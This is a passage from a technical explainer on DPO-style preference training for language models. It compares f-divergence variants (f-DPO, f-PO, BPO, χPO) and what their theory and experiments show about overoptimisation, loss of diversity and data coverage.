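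TR-DPO thus seems to delay the decline as well as raise the peak, though only one group has measured this, on a small model. With either TR-DPO or a variable beta, the policy can still change in ways that don't affect the loss. If each pair has its own positive $\beta_i$, the loss still depends only on the gaps $q_i^\top \ell$, so any change to the policy that preserves all the gaps also preserves the loss. A different reference shifts the gaps by constants, which doesn't constrain those changes either. These methods can alter the path of training and how soon it reaches harmful responses, but their losses don't prevent it from reaching them.

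Raising beta late in training does not correct a policy that has already drifted too far. When each pair has one judgement, the gradient pushes the gap wider at every positive beta, so a higher beta cannot reverse the drift. For a pair with a gap of 20, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the gradient by a factor of about 500, so the gap barely changes after that. For a pair with a gap of −20, the same change makes the gradient more than five times as large. A late increase would therefore concentrate the remaining training on pairs the policy has failed to learn, including any mislabelled ones.

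## What changes when another divergence replaces the reverse KL?

DPO's derivation starts from a reverse KL penalty but also works for some other divergences. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) identifies them and names the resulting method f-DPO.

### The family of f-divergences

An f-divergence takes a convex function $f$ of the probability ratio $u = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and averages it over the reference model's outputs:

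$$D_f(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(u)\big], \qquad f(1) = 0.$$

If the two models agree, $u = 1$ everywhere and the divergence is zero. If they differ, some ratios lie above 1 and others below, but because $f$ is convex, its average cannot fall below zero. Each choice of $f$ penalises the same departures differently. For example, as $u$ approaches zero, the forward KL's $-\log u$ grows without limit, while the reverse KL's $u \log u$ stays finite.

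| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $f'(u)$ | $f'$ as $u \to 0$ | $f'$ as $u \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u \log u$ | $\log u + 1$ | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $-1/u$ | $-\infty$ | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $u \log u - (u+1) \log \frac{u+1}{2}$ | $\log \frac{2u}{1+u}$ | $-\infty$ | $\log 2$ |
| Alpha, $0 < \alpha < 1$ | $\frac{u^{1-\alpha} - (1-\alpha)u - \alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | $\frac{1 - u^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$ | $-\infty$ | $1/\alpha$ |
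| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2} \lvert u - 1 \rvert$ | $-\frac{1}{2}$ or $\frac{1}{2}$ | $-\frac{1}{2}$ | $\frac{1}{2}$ |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $2(u-1)$ | $-2$ | $\infty$ |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two. The alpha-divergences range from the reverse KL at $\alpha = 0$ to the forward KL at $\alpha = 1$.

### From the penalty to a loss

As before, the policy should maximise average reward minus beta times the divergence. Its probabilities must also sum to 1 and not be negative. For a single prompt, the Lagrangian adds a multiplier for each of these constraints:

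$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f(u) - \lambda \Big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\Big) + \sum_y \mu(y)\, \pi(y), \qquad \mu(y) \geq 0.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) = \beta f'(u) + \lambda - \mu(y).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did. But $\mu(y)$ can differ between responses, and nobody can compute it from a preference pair.

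Wang and colleagues remove $\mu(y)$ using complementary slackness, a standard condition on optima of this kind, which requires $\mu(y)\,\pi(y) = 0$. The multiplier can therefore be non-zero only for a response with zero probability. If $f'$ falls to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero, the optimal policy gives every response some probability, because raising a response's probability slightly above zero would reduce the penalty faster than it could reduce the reward. Every $\mu(y)$ is then zero. They express this by requiring that $f'$ be invertible and undefined at zero, and that the reference give every response some probability.

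Chi-squared fails because its $f'$ can't go below $-2$. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and beta is 0.1. A reward difference of 1 would require the two ratios to differ by 5, but they sum to 2, so they can't differ by more than 2. The optimal policy therefore drops the worse response. The formula $\beta f'(u)$ then gives a reward difference of 0.4, and the unknown $\mu$ accounts for the missing 0.6. Total variation fails for the same reason, and also because its $f'$ takes only two values, so it can't distinguish a response that has become twice as likely from one that has become a thousand times as likely.

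For the divergences that pass, the f-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big)\Big].$$

With the reverse KL this is the ordinary DPO loss. With the forward KL the margin is $\beta\,(1/u_l - 1/u_w)$, and with Jensen-Shannon it is

$$\beta \left[h - \log \frac{1+u_w}{1+u_l}\right].$$

A developer can therefore change the divergence by editing one line of the loss.

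### One pair under four divergences

At a beta of 0.1, a 90% preference requires a difference of 21.97 between $f'(u_w)$ and $f'(u_l)$. Under the reverse KL, this is the same gap of 21.97 nats as before. The policy can reach it by making the rejected response less likely, the chosen one more likely, or both. The table gives the ratio each divergence requires when only one response's ratio changes and the other stays at $u = 1$. The values are calculated from the formulas, not measured on a trained model.

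| Divergence | Ratio $u_l$ if only the rejected response moves | Ratio $u_w$ if only the chosen response moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $2.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion |
| Jensen-Shannon | $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | out of reach |
| Alpha, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.0070 | out of reach |
| Forward KL | 0.044 | out of reach |

To fit a 9 to 1 preference, the forward KL requires cutting the rejected response to about a twenty-third of its reference probability, whereas the reverse KL requires cutting it by a factor of billions. If annotators really were split that way, the forward KL's target looks far more reasonable.

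Under the last three divergences, $f'$ has an upper limit, so raising the chosen response's probability adds little to the margin, and almost all of the margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. From $u_w = 1$, $f'$ can rise by at most 0.69 for Jensen-Shannon, 1 for the forward KL and 2 for $\alpha = 0.5$. At a beta of 0.1, making the chosen response a million times as likely would therefore lift the predicted preference from 50% to no more than 51.7%, 52.5% and 55% respectively.

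Because of this asymmetry, the loss can favour a worse policy that lowers the probability of both judged responses. In the earlier example with three equally likely responses and a single judgement that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, ordinary DPO gave the same loss to a policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 as to one with 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89, which puts most of its probability on the unjudged response. With the forward KL, the difference in $f'$ is 3.3 for the first policy and 30 for the second, so the second has the lower loss. With Jensen-Shannon, the values are 1.2 and 2.1, so the second again has the lower loss.

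An actual forward KL penalty would make the second policy expensive, but f-DPO, like DPO, uses the divergence only to convert probabilities into rewards.

The divergence also changes the size of the updates. Ordinary DPO gives the gradients of the two log-probabilities equal weight. f-DPO also multiplies each gradient by $u f''(u)$, which is $1/u$ for the forward KL, $u^{-\alpha}$ for the alpha-divergences and $1/(1+u)$ for Jensen-Shannon. If the policy ranks a pair wrongly and the chosen response has fallen to 1% of its reference probability, the forward KL makes the gradient that would raise that probability 100 times larger. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly soon stop contributing, because a small fall in the rejected response's probability produces a large margin. A few badly ranked pairs could therefore dominate a batch.

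Jensen-Shannon stays close to the reverse KL by comparison. When both ratios are far below 1, its margin is almost exactly $\beta h$. Whenever the chosen response has the higher ratio, the Jensen-Shannon margin is smaller than DPO's for the same gap. At equal beta, fitting the same preference with Jensen-Shannon should therefore separate the two responses slightly more than with the reverse KL.

### What the experiments measured

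Wang and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They compared f-DPO at a beta of 0.1 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. For each divergence, f-DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model, even though PPO trained directly on the true reward. Putting the forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty into PPO's reward made training unstable, because these penalties are much larger than the reverse KL penalty. Among the f-DPO models, predictive entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, was lowest with the reverse KL, higher with Jensen-Shannon and highest with the forward KL.

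They then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and measured the diversity of 25 sampled responses to each prompt and accuracy, apparently the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, repeated the comparison on the same dataset with a model of the same size, but had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the chosen responses. The table combines both sets of runs. Their entropies are on different scales, so only values within the same column can be compared.

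| Divergence | Accuracy, 2023 runs | Entropy, 2023 runs | Win rate, 2025 runs | Entropy, 2025 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 33.5 | 3.508 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.19 | 12.25 | 48.5 | 2.801 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 52.0 | 2.723 |
| Alpha, $\alpha = 0.1$ | – | – | 47.5 | 3.125 |
| Alpha, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 59.77 | 12.85 | – | – |
| Alpha, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 61.72 | 12.90 | – | – |
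| Alpha, $\alpha = 0.7$ | 57.42 | 12.98 | – | – |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 34.5 | 3.354 |

Both sets of runs show a trade-off between the two KLs. Models trained with the forward KL stay diverse but learn little of the preferences. Their 54% accuracy is barely better than guessing, and their 34.5% win rate is only one percentage point above that of the model before preference training.

The results for Jensen-Shannon are too close to the reverse KL's to rank the two. All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests that Wang and colleagues tested on 256 pairs. If so, the reverse KL's lead of 67.19% to 66.80% is a single pair. Every win rate in the 2025 runs is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with 200 prompts and would mean a standard error of about 3.5 points. Jensen-Shannon's entropy was slightly higher than the reverse KL's in Wang and colleagues' study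 and slightly lower in the 2025 runs. Within Wang and colleagues' study, the samples overlapped slightly more under Jensen-Shannon at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4, and slightly less at 1.0. Jensen-Shannon also did better than the reverse KL when GPT-4 compared the models on MT-Bench, reversing the order of their accuracies.

Kim and colleagues also tried a chi-squared variant from other work, which adds a KL term so that $f'$ falls to minus infinity at zero and the derivation holds. This variant had the highest win rate of the f-DPO models, 53.5%, and the lowest entropy, 2.369. It had no such advantage in summarisation with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where it won 46% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 47%.

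In their last experiment, Wang and colleagues measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They trained Pythia-2.8B with each divergence at betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Calibration error on preference pairs grew during training, but it grew less with a larger beta. They also proved that the divergence between the policy and the reference model limits how far the policy's calibration error can exceed the reference's. For the KL, the bound on each prompt's contribution is $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative once the KL passes 0.125 nats, and DPO policies routinely go well beyond that.

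### Overoptimisation or only diversity?

A model can lose diversity without overoptimising. If many of the reference model's answers are bad, a better policy should give fewer of them, and its entropy will fall while its quality rises. A test for overoptimisation therefore needs quality measurements at several points in training or at several betas.

The film-review experiment comes closest to measuring overoptimisation, because it plots a true reward against divergence. But Wang and colleagues used it to compare f-DPO with PPO, not to find where the reward peaks. On Anthropic's dialogues, both studies report one final model for each divergence. The calibration curves follow training at three betas, but a model's confidence on preference pairs is weak evidence of the quality of what it writes.

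Comparing divergences at the same beta is also a problem, because beta has a different meaning in each loss. Kim and colleagues used the same beta, learning rate and batch size for every method. By the arithmetic above, a beta of 0.1 requires much less movement under the forward KL than under the reverse KL. The forward KL model's entropy of 3.354 is much closer to the untrained model's 3.508 than to DPO's 2.801. Its diversity may therefore come mainly from having learned less, and ordinary DPO with a larger beta might have given a similar result.

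A proper test, which neither study ran, would repeat Rafailov and colleagues' sweep with each divergence and plot the win rates against a common measure of distance. A divergence that protects against overoptimisation would have a higher peak or a slower decline on that plot.

### Is the reverse KL to blame for lost diversity?

Wang and colleagues gave the familiar reason for moving away from the reverse KL, which is that it is mode-seeking. In the textbook account, a distribution fitted with the reverse KL settles on one of the target's peaks and ignores the others, while one fitted with the forward KL, which is mass-covering, spreads over everything the target allows. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks.

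The textbook picture depends on the bell curve being unable to match the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that with a sufficiently flexible model, minimising either KL reproduces both humps, because each KL is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A language model is much more like the flexible case. The picture can also fail for a bell curve. In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a bell curve fitted to a two-humped mixture with the reverse KL covered both humps, because the reverse KL also favours keeping some variance.

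In preference training, moreover, the policy isn't trying to match the reference. It approaches the optimum of reward minus penalty, and the question is whether that optimum is diverse. For the reverse KL, the optimum satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

At a beta of 0.001, a common value in reinforcement learning, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two responses that are equally likely under the reference about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that when two responses have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities the same as under the reference. If one correct answer was rare compared with another that has the same reward, it stays so at any beta. This also holds for the forward KL and every other f-divergence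 that meets Wang and colleagues' condition, because responses with equal rewards then have equal values of $u$.

When one response has a higher reward and another is more probable under the reference, beta determines which one the policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good responses, the first with a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the second with a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at a beta of $0.25/1.90$, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the policy favoured the first response at a beta of 0.15 and the second at 0.10.

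With a forward KL penalty, the optimum has a different shape:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Probability now falls in inverse proportion to the shortfall in reward, rather than exponentially. Take again two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0 and a beta of 0.1. The forward KL's optimum favours the better response by 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 for the reverse KL and 66,000 to 1 for Jensen-Shannon. The forward KL does give the more diverse policy at this beta, but the reverse KL gives the same odds of 20 to 1 at a beta of one third. With only two responses, changing the divergence does nothing that changing beta couldn't.

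With many responses, the two shapes are no longer the same. At a beta of 0.1, a response whose reward is one unit below the best can keep nearly a tenth of its reference probability under the forward KL, but almost none under the reverse KL. Keeping such responses raises entropy but also makes bad answers more frequent, which may help explain the forward KL's poor win rate.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. Across several betas and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary KL regularisation collapsed to a single answer, usually the 1 that the model had initially favoured. The optimum they had derived would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so training must have caused some of the collapse. They then raised the rewards of correct but rare answers just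 enough to make the optimum uniform over good answers. Many runs now produced both numbers about equally often, and the correction worked with either the reverse or the forward KL.

The abstract for the ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the claim more cautiously. It describes the regulariser's role as more nuanced than the labels suggest, because the regulariser both shapes the target and determines which divergence training implicitly minimises. The analysis of the target applies directly to f-DPO, which has the same objective. The experiments are less applicable because they used small betas, rewards that were often exactly equal, and policies that learned from their own samples.

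*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still gives the older explanation, attributing the collapse of reasoning models to methods that minimise the reverse KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. This is closer to GX-Chen and colleagues' view, and it fits the formula for the optimum, in which the reward term causes the concentration and beta limits it.

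### Comparisons in reinforcement learning

Both f-DPO comparisons used small models. The more recent evidence comes mostly from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the results conflict. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty improved both the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved in at least one of several attempts. With a reverse KL penalty, or none, the second measure fell and the models forgot earlier skills. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results on mathematics from the reverse KL with Qwen3-1.7B, and suggests that the forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for the task.

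One reason for the disagreement may be how far the models moved. Near the reference, where every $u$ is close to 1, a Taylor expansion gives

$$D_f(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \frac{f''(1)}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(u-1)^2\big].$$

The linear term vanishes because $u$ averages to 1 under the reference. The value of $f''(1)$ is 1 for both KLs and for the alpha-divergences, and ½ for Jensen-Shannon as defined in the table. For small moves, then, these penalties differ only by a constant factor, which beta can absorb. In line with this, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that penalties based on the two KLs gave Llama 3 8B a similar trade-off between performance and distance on mathematics problems at low KL. The paper suggests that the choice might matter in longer training, where the policy moves much further.

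DPO normally operates outside this small-move region. A gap of 22 nats means that at least one of the two ratios is very far from 1, so the divergences do differ in the DPO loss. However, the reinforcement-learning results can't show which divergence is best for DPO, because those methods compute the penalty on actual samples. In *The Choice of Divergence*, for example, the forward KL makes the model keep rehearsing its earlier behaviour, which a forward KL in the f-DPO loss does not do.

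### Changing the matching loss instead

Two later methods use similar mathematics but keep the reverse KL penalty, and therefore DPO's optimal policy $\pi^*$. They change how the loss measures the policy's distance from that optimum. With unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, this change would not affect the final policy, whereas f-DPO would still arrive at a different policy for each divergence.

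The first is f-PO. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, minimise an f-divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$, after rescaling both by beta. For ordinary preference pairs with margin $m = \beta h$, the loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\, f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(m)}{1-\varepsilon}\right) + \varepsilon\, f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small assumed rate of wrong labels. For any suitable $f$, the minimum lies at $\sigma(m) = 1 - \varepsilon$, so the choice affects only the path of training. With $f(u) = -\log u$ and $\varepsilon$ approaching zero, the loss is DPO's.

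Papers use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently. Han and colleagues call the divergence behind DPO's loss the reverse KL, and acknowledge in a footnote that their convention differs from other papers'. Kim and colleagues call the same divergence the forward KL. If "reverse" means averaging over the trained model's outputs, as it has so far, then DPO combines a reverse KL penalty towards the reference with a forward KL loss towards the optimum. A claim that the forward KL helps or hurts therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which two distributions it compares and which one it averages over.

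Combined with SimPO, an alpha-divergence version of f-PO scored 45.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 44.7% for SimPO alone. On Arena-Hard, the combination scored slightly lower, at 33.5% against 33.8%. In Kim and colleagues' runs with Pythia-2.8B, all four versions of f-PO had lower entropy than DPO and higher win rates against the chosen responses.

Kim and colleagues' own method, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), treats training as the estimation of a ratio. Let $R = e^{-\beta h}$, the model's odds that annotators would prefer the rejected response. The loss penalises the difference between $R$ and the true odds with a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function $\varphi$ lies above its tangent line. The true odds are unknown, but they enter only through the sampled preferences:

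$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(R)\,R - \varphi(R) - \varphi'(1/R)\big].$$

One choice of $\varphi$ gives DPO, and others have the same optimum but weight the pairs differently during training. Kim and colleagues recommend SBA, which has a parameter that controls how much weight goes to pairs the model already ranks confidently. On Anthropic's dialogues, SBA won 57.0% of comparisons to DPO's 48.5% and had higher entropy (3.010 compared with 2.801). On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding SBA to SimPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 55.9%. The larger tests didn't include f-DPO with different divergences.

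The improvement in both win rate and entropy suggests that DPO's usual trade-off between them isn't inevitable. But the result comes from final models at a single beta, so it doesn't show what happens with longer training. The formulas give some cause for concern when each pair has only one judgement. DPO's gradient on a pair's margin $m$ shrinks as the margin grows. In the BPO variant KLIEP, the loss for a pair is $R + \log R$, or $e^{-m} - m$, which falls without limit as the margin grows. The size of its gradient never drops below 1, whereas DPO's is 0.018 at a margin of 4. KLIEP and DPO share the same optimum when annotators disagree in known proportions, but on unanimous pairs KLIEP keeps widening the margin until training ends.

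## Can the choice of divergence guarantee against overoptimisation?

Wang and colleagues showed which divergences can replace the reverse KL in DPO, but their derivation gives no reason to prefer any of them. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared term to the KL penalty and prove that, under certain assumptions, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover well. Their method, χPO, changes one line of the DPO loss.

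### Concentrability

Concentrability measures how well the data cover a policy's responses. If the reference model produced the data, the concentrability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u^2\big],$$

averaged over prompts. The reference itself has a concentrability of 1. The value grows as a policy concentrates on responses that the reference rarely gives, and it always equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence $\mathbb{E}[(u-1)^2]$.

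Huang and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four possible responses. Suppose the dataset contains 100 comparisons, each between two responses produced by the reference model.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Concentrability of always giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| $y_1$ | 0.5% | 1 | 200 |
| $y_2$ | 0.5% | 0 | 200 |
| $y_3$ | 49% | 0 | about 2 |

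Among the 200 sampled responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear once each on average, and there is a 13% chance that neither appears, in which case no method could determine which of the two is better. But the data contain plenty of evidence about $y_0$, so a good method should at least match the policy that always outputs $y_0$.

Guarantees for DPO depend on all-policy concentrability, the concentrability of the worst-covered policy DPO might choose, which is 200 here. For a language model, that policy always outputs some extremely unlikely text, so an all-policy guarantee is practically useless. A single-policy guarantee depends only on the concentrability of the policy one hopes to match, so the number of comparisons needed to match $y_0$ is proportional to 2. This guarantee is stronger because it requires the data to cover much less. It also implies that training can't make the policy much worse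 than the reference, whose concentrability is 1.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Suppose the implicit reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model. Write $e(y)$ for the error on a single response. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's own responses is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[|e(y)|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,|e(y)|\big] \leq \varepsilon \sqrt{C^\pi}.$$

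A penalty that protects against this error has to grow at least as fast as the error can, and the KL divergence doesn't. If a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response whose reference probability is one in a million, its KL divergence is only about 1.06 nats, which at a beta of 0.1 is a penalty of 0.11 in units of reward. The policy's concentrability is about 10,000, so the average error could be 100 times $\varepsilon$.

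If the penalty is $\beta C^\pi$ instead, the possible error minus the penalty is $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} - \beta C^\pi$, which is never more than $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however far the policy moves. This is an example of pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of subtracting an allowance for possible error from a response's estimated reward.

### The χPO loss

Plain chi-squared fails the condition for f-DPO because its derivative stays finite at zero, so Huang and colleagues keep the KL term alongside it:

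$$f(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}(u-1)^2 + u \log u, \qquad f'(u) = u + \log u.$$

The loss therefore uses $u + \log u$ where DPO uses $\log u$. It also clips the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta(u_w + \log u_w) - \beta(u_l + \log u_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, with 0 as the smallest, and the clip keeps the margin between $-2R$ and $2R$. Once a pair's margin exceeds $2R$, its gradient is zero, so even a pair with a single judgement eventually stops pushing the responses apart. But a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by more than $2R$ also has no gradient, so training can't correct it directly.

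The new link strongly restrains increases in probability, but it restrains decreases only slightly more than DPO does. The earlier 90% preference at a beta of 0.1 requires a difference of 21.97 in $f'(u)$. If the rejected response stays at its reference probability, the chosen one needs to become only about 20 times as likely under χPO, compared with $9^{10}$ times under DPO. If only the rejected response moves, χPO reduces it to $7.8 \times 10^{-10}$ of its reference probability, while DPO reduces it to $2.9 \times 10^{-10}$.

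χPO's asymmetry is the opposite of the forward KL's. χPO multiplies the gradient of each log-probability by $u + 1$, so when the chosen response has the higher ratio, χPO pushes it up more strongly than it pushes the rejected one down. In the earlier example of three equally likely responses and a single judgement that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, the difference in $f'$ is 4.7 for the policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and 2.6 for the one with 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. χPO therefore gives the better policy a lower loss, whereas the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon gave the worse one a lower loss.

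But with two contradictory judgements between $y_1$ and $y_2$, χPO's loss, like DPO's, places no limit on $y_3$. Part of the protection against such off-data responses comes from sampling the data from the reference. If the reference produces $y_3$ a third of the time, the chance that ten pairs sampled from it never include $y_3$ is 0.03%. A response missing from a large dataset must be rare under the reference, and a limit on $u$ then keeps it rare under the policy.

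### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theorem assumes that the reference model produced both responses in every pair, and that judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and $R$. The set $\Pi$ of policies that training can choose from must include the exact optimum for the mixed penalty. For every policy in that set, the margin between any two responses, judged or not, must be at most some constant $V$. Training must also find the minimum of the loss. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the χPO policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

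$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim A\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi}{n}} + \beta\, C^\pi + \frac{A^2}{\beta n}, \qquad A = V e^{2R} \sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)},$$

for every comparison policy $\pi$ at once. $J$ is the average true reward, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The term $\beta C^\pi$ is the price of caution, since a large beta holds the policy back even where the data are good. The term with $1/\beta$ is the error from overoptimisation. The best beta balances them at $A/\sqrt{C^\pi n}$, which leaves a total error proportional to $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$. A developer doesn't know $C^\pi$, and Huang and colleagues give no way to find the best beta from data. Setting beta to $A/\sqrt{n}$ works without that knowledge but makes the error grow with $C^\pi$ rather than its square root.

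In the four-response example, suppose neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ appears in the data and training settles on the wrong reward function, which gives $y_2$ a reward of 1 and $y_1$ a reward of 0. At a beta of 0.05, the resulting policies are as follows.

| Policy | Probability of $y_0$ | Probability of $y_2$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.002 |
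| χPO | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0.47 |

Both policies fit the same false reward. DPO can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, while χPO can multiply it by at most a factor of the order of $1 + R/\beta$, which is too small to make $y_2$ common because $y_2$ starts out so rare. DPO also shows likelihood displacement here, since the probability of $y_0$ collapses although many judgements in the data favour it.

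A larger beta would help DPO in this example. The best value, about 0.22, gives $y_0$ a probability of 83%, not far below χPO's 95%. The difference between the two methods matters more as data accumulate. In a related example with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's error can shrink no faster than $1/\log n$ at any beta, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Starting from 100 comparisons, χPO needs 400 to halve its error and DPO needs at least 10,000.

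The theorem describes how the error scales, but it can't be used to estimate how much data an actual run needs. Even with $R = 1$, $V = 2$ and a concentrability of 2, an error of 0.1 requires about 44,000 comparisons for each unit of $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$, ignoring constants. For a model with a billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, that logarithm could be as large as 11 billion.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is also essential. If preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove this with an example in which only two preference models are possible. They offer an iterative version of χPO for such preferences, but its guarantee requires broader coverage.

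### χPO in a summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summaries, using a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Both methods used the same learning rate and other settings. GPT-4o judged the final checkpoints' summaries against a baseline. The win rates below are averages over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| Beta | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
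|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

This experiment varies all three controls at once. With a beta of 0.05 and one epoch, which Huang and colleagues regard as a standard set-up for DPO, changing the divergence makes no measurable difference, but it matters when the other two controls are set badly. At a beta of 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never win, while χPO's win rate stays above 50%. In runs measured every 250 steps, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, whereas χPO improved for longer and levelled off.

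χPO still overoptimised, losing 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at a beta of 0.05. Nor did it reach a clearly higher peak than DPO. Its advantage is that mistakes in beta and training length cost less. Huang and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of beta, but the two values in the table differ by a factor of only 10.

At the same beta, χPO also ended with a much lower KL divergence from the reference model, so some of its stability may come from a stronger penalty. DPO might have degraded less over four epochs with a beta of 0.5 than it did with 0.05. The theory predicts that no beta would let DPO match χPO, but two betas are too few to test this.

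Independent results are mixed, since the similar variant that Kim and colleagues tested beat DPO on dialogues but not in summarisation.

### When another model wrote the responses

The main objection to χPO's guarantee is that the reference model often didn't produce the data. The responses in UltraFeedback come from 17 language models (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025), including proprietary models such as GPT-4 (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026). A developer who trains a small model on such data can't compute how likely GPT-4 was to write each response. The ratio $u$ then measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, but not how well the data cover the policy's responses.

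The mismatch can make χPO cautious about the wrong responses. Barla and colleagues simulated a choice among three responses with average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. The best response made up 93% of the responses in the data. When the reference had the same probabilities as the data, χPO did better than DPO. They then used a reference that gave the best response a probability of 0.025% and one of the others 99.95%, with a beta of 0.001. χPO failed because it treated the response that appeared most often in the data as the most uncertain.

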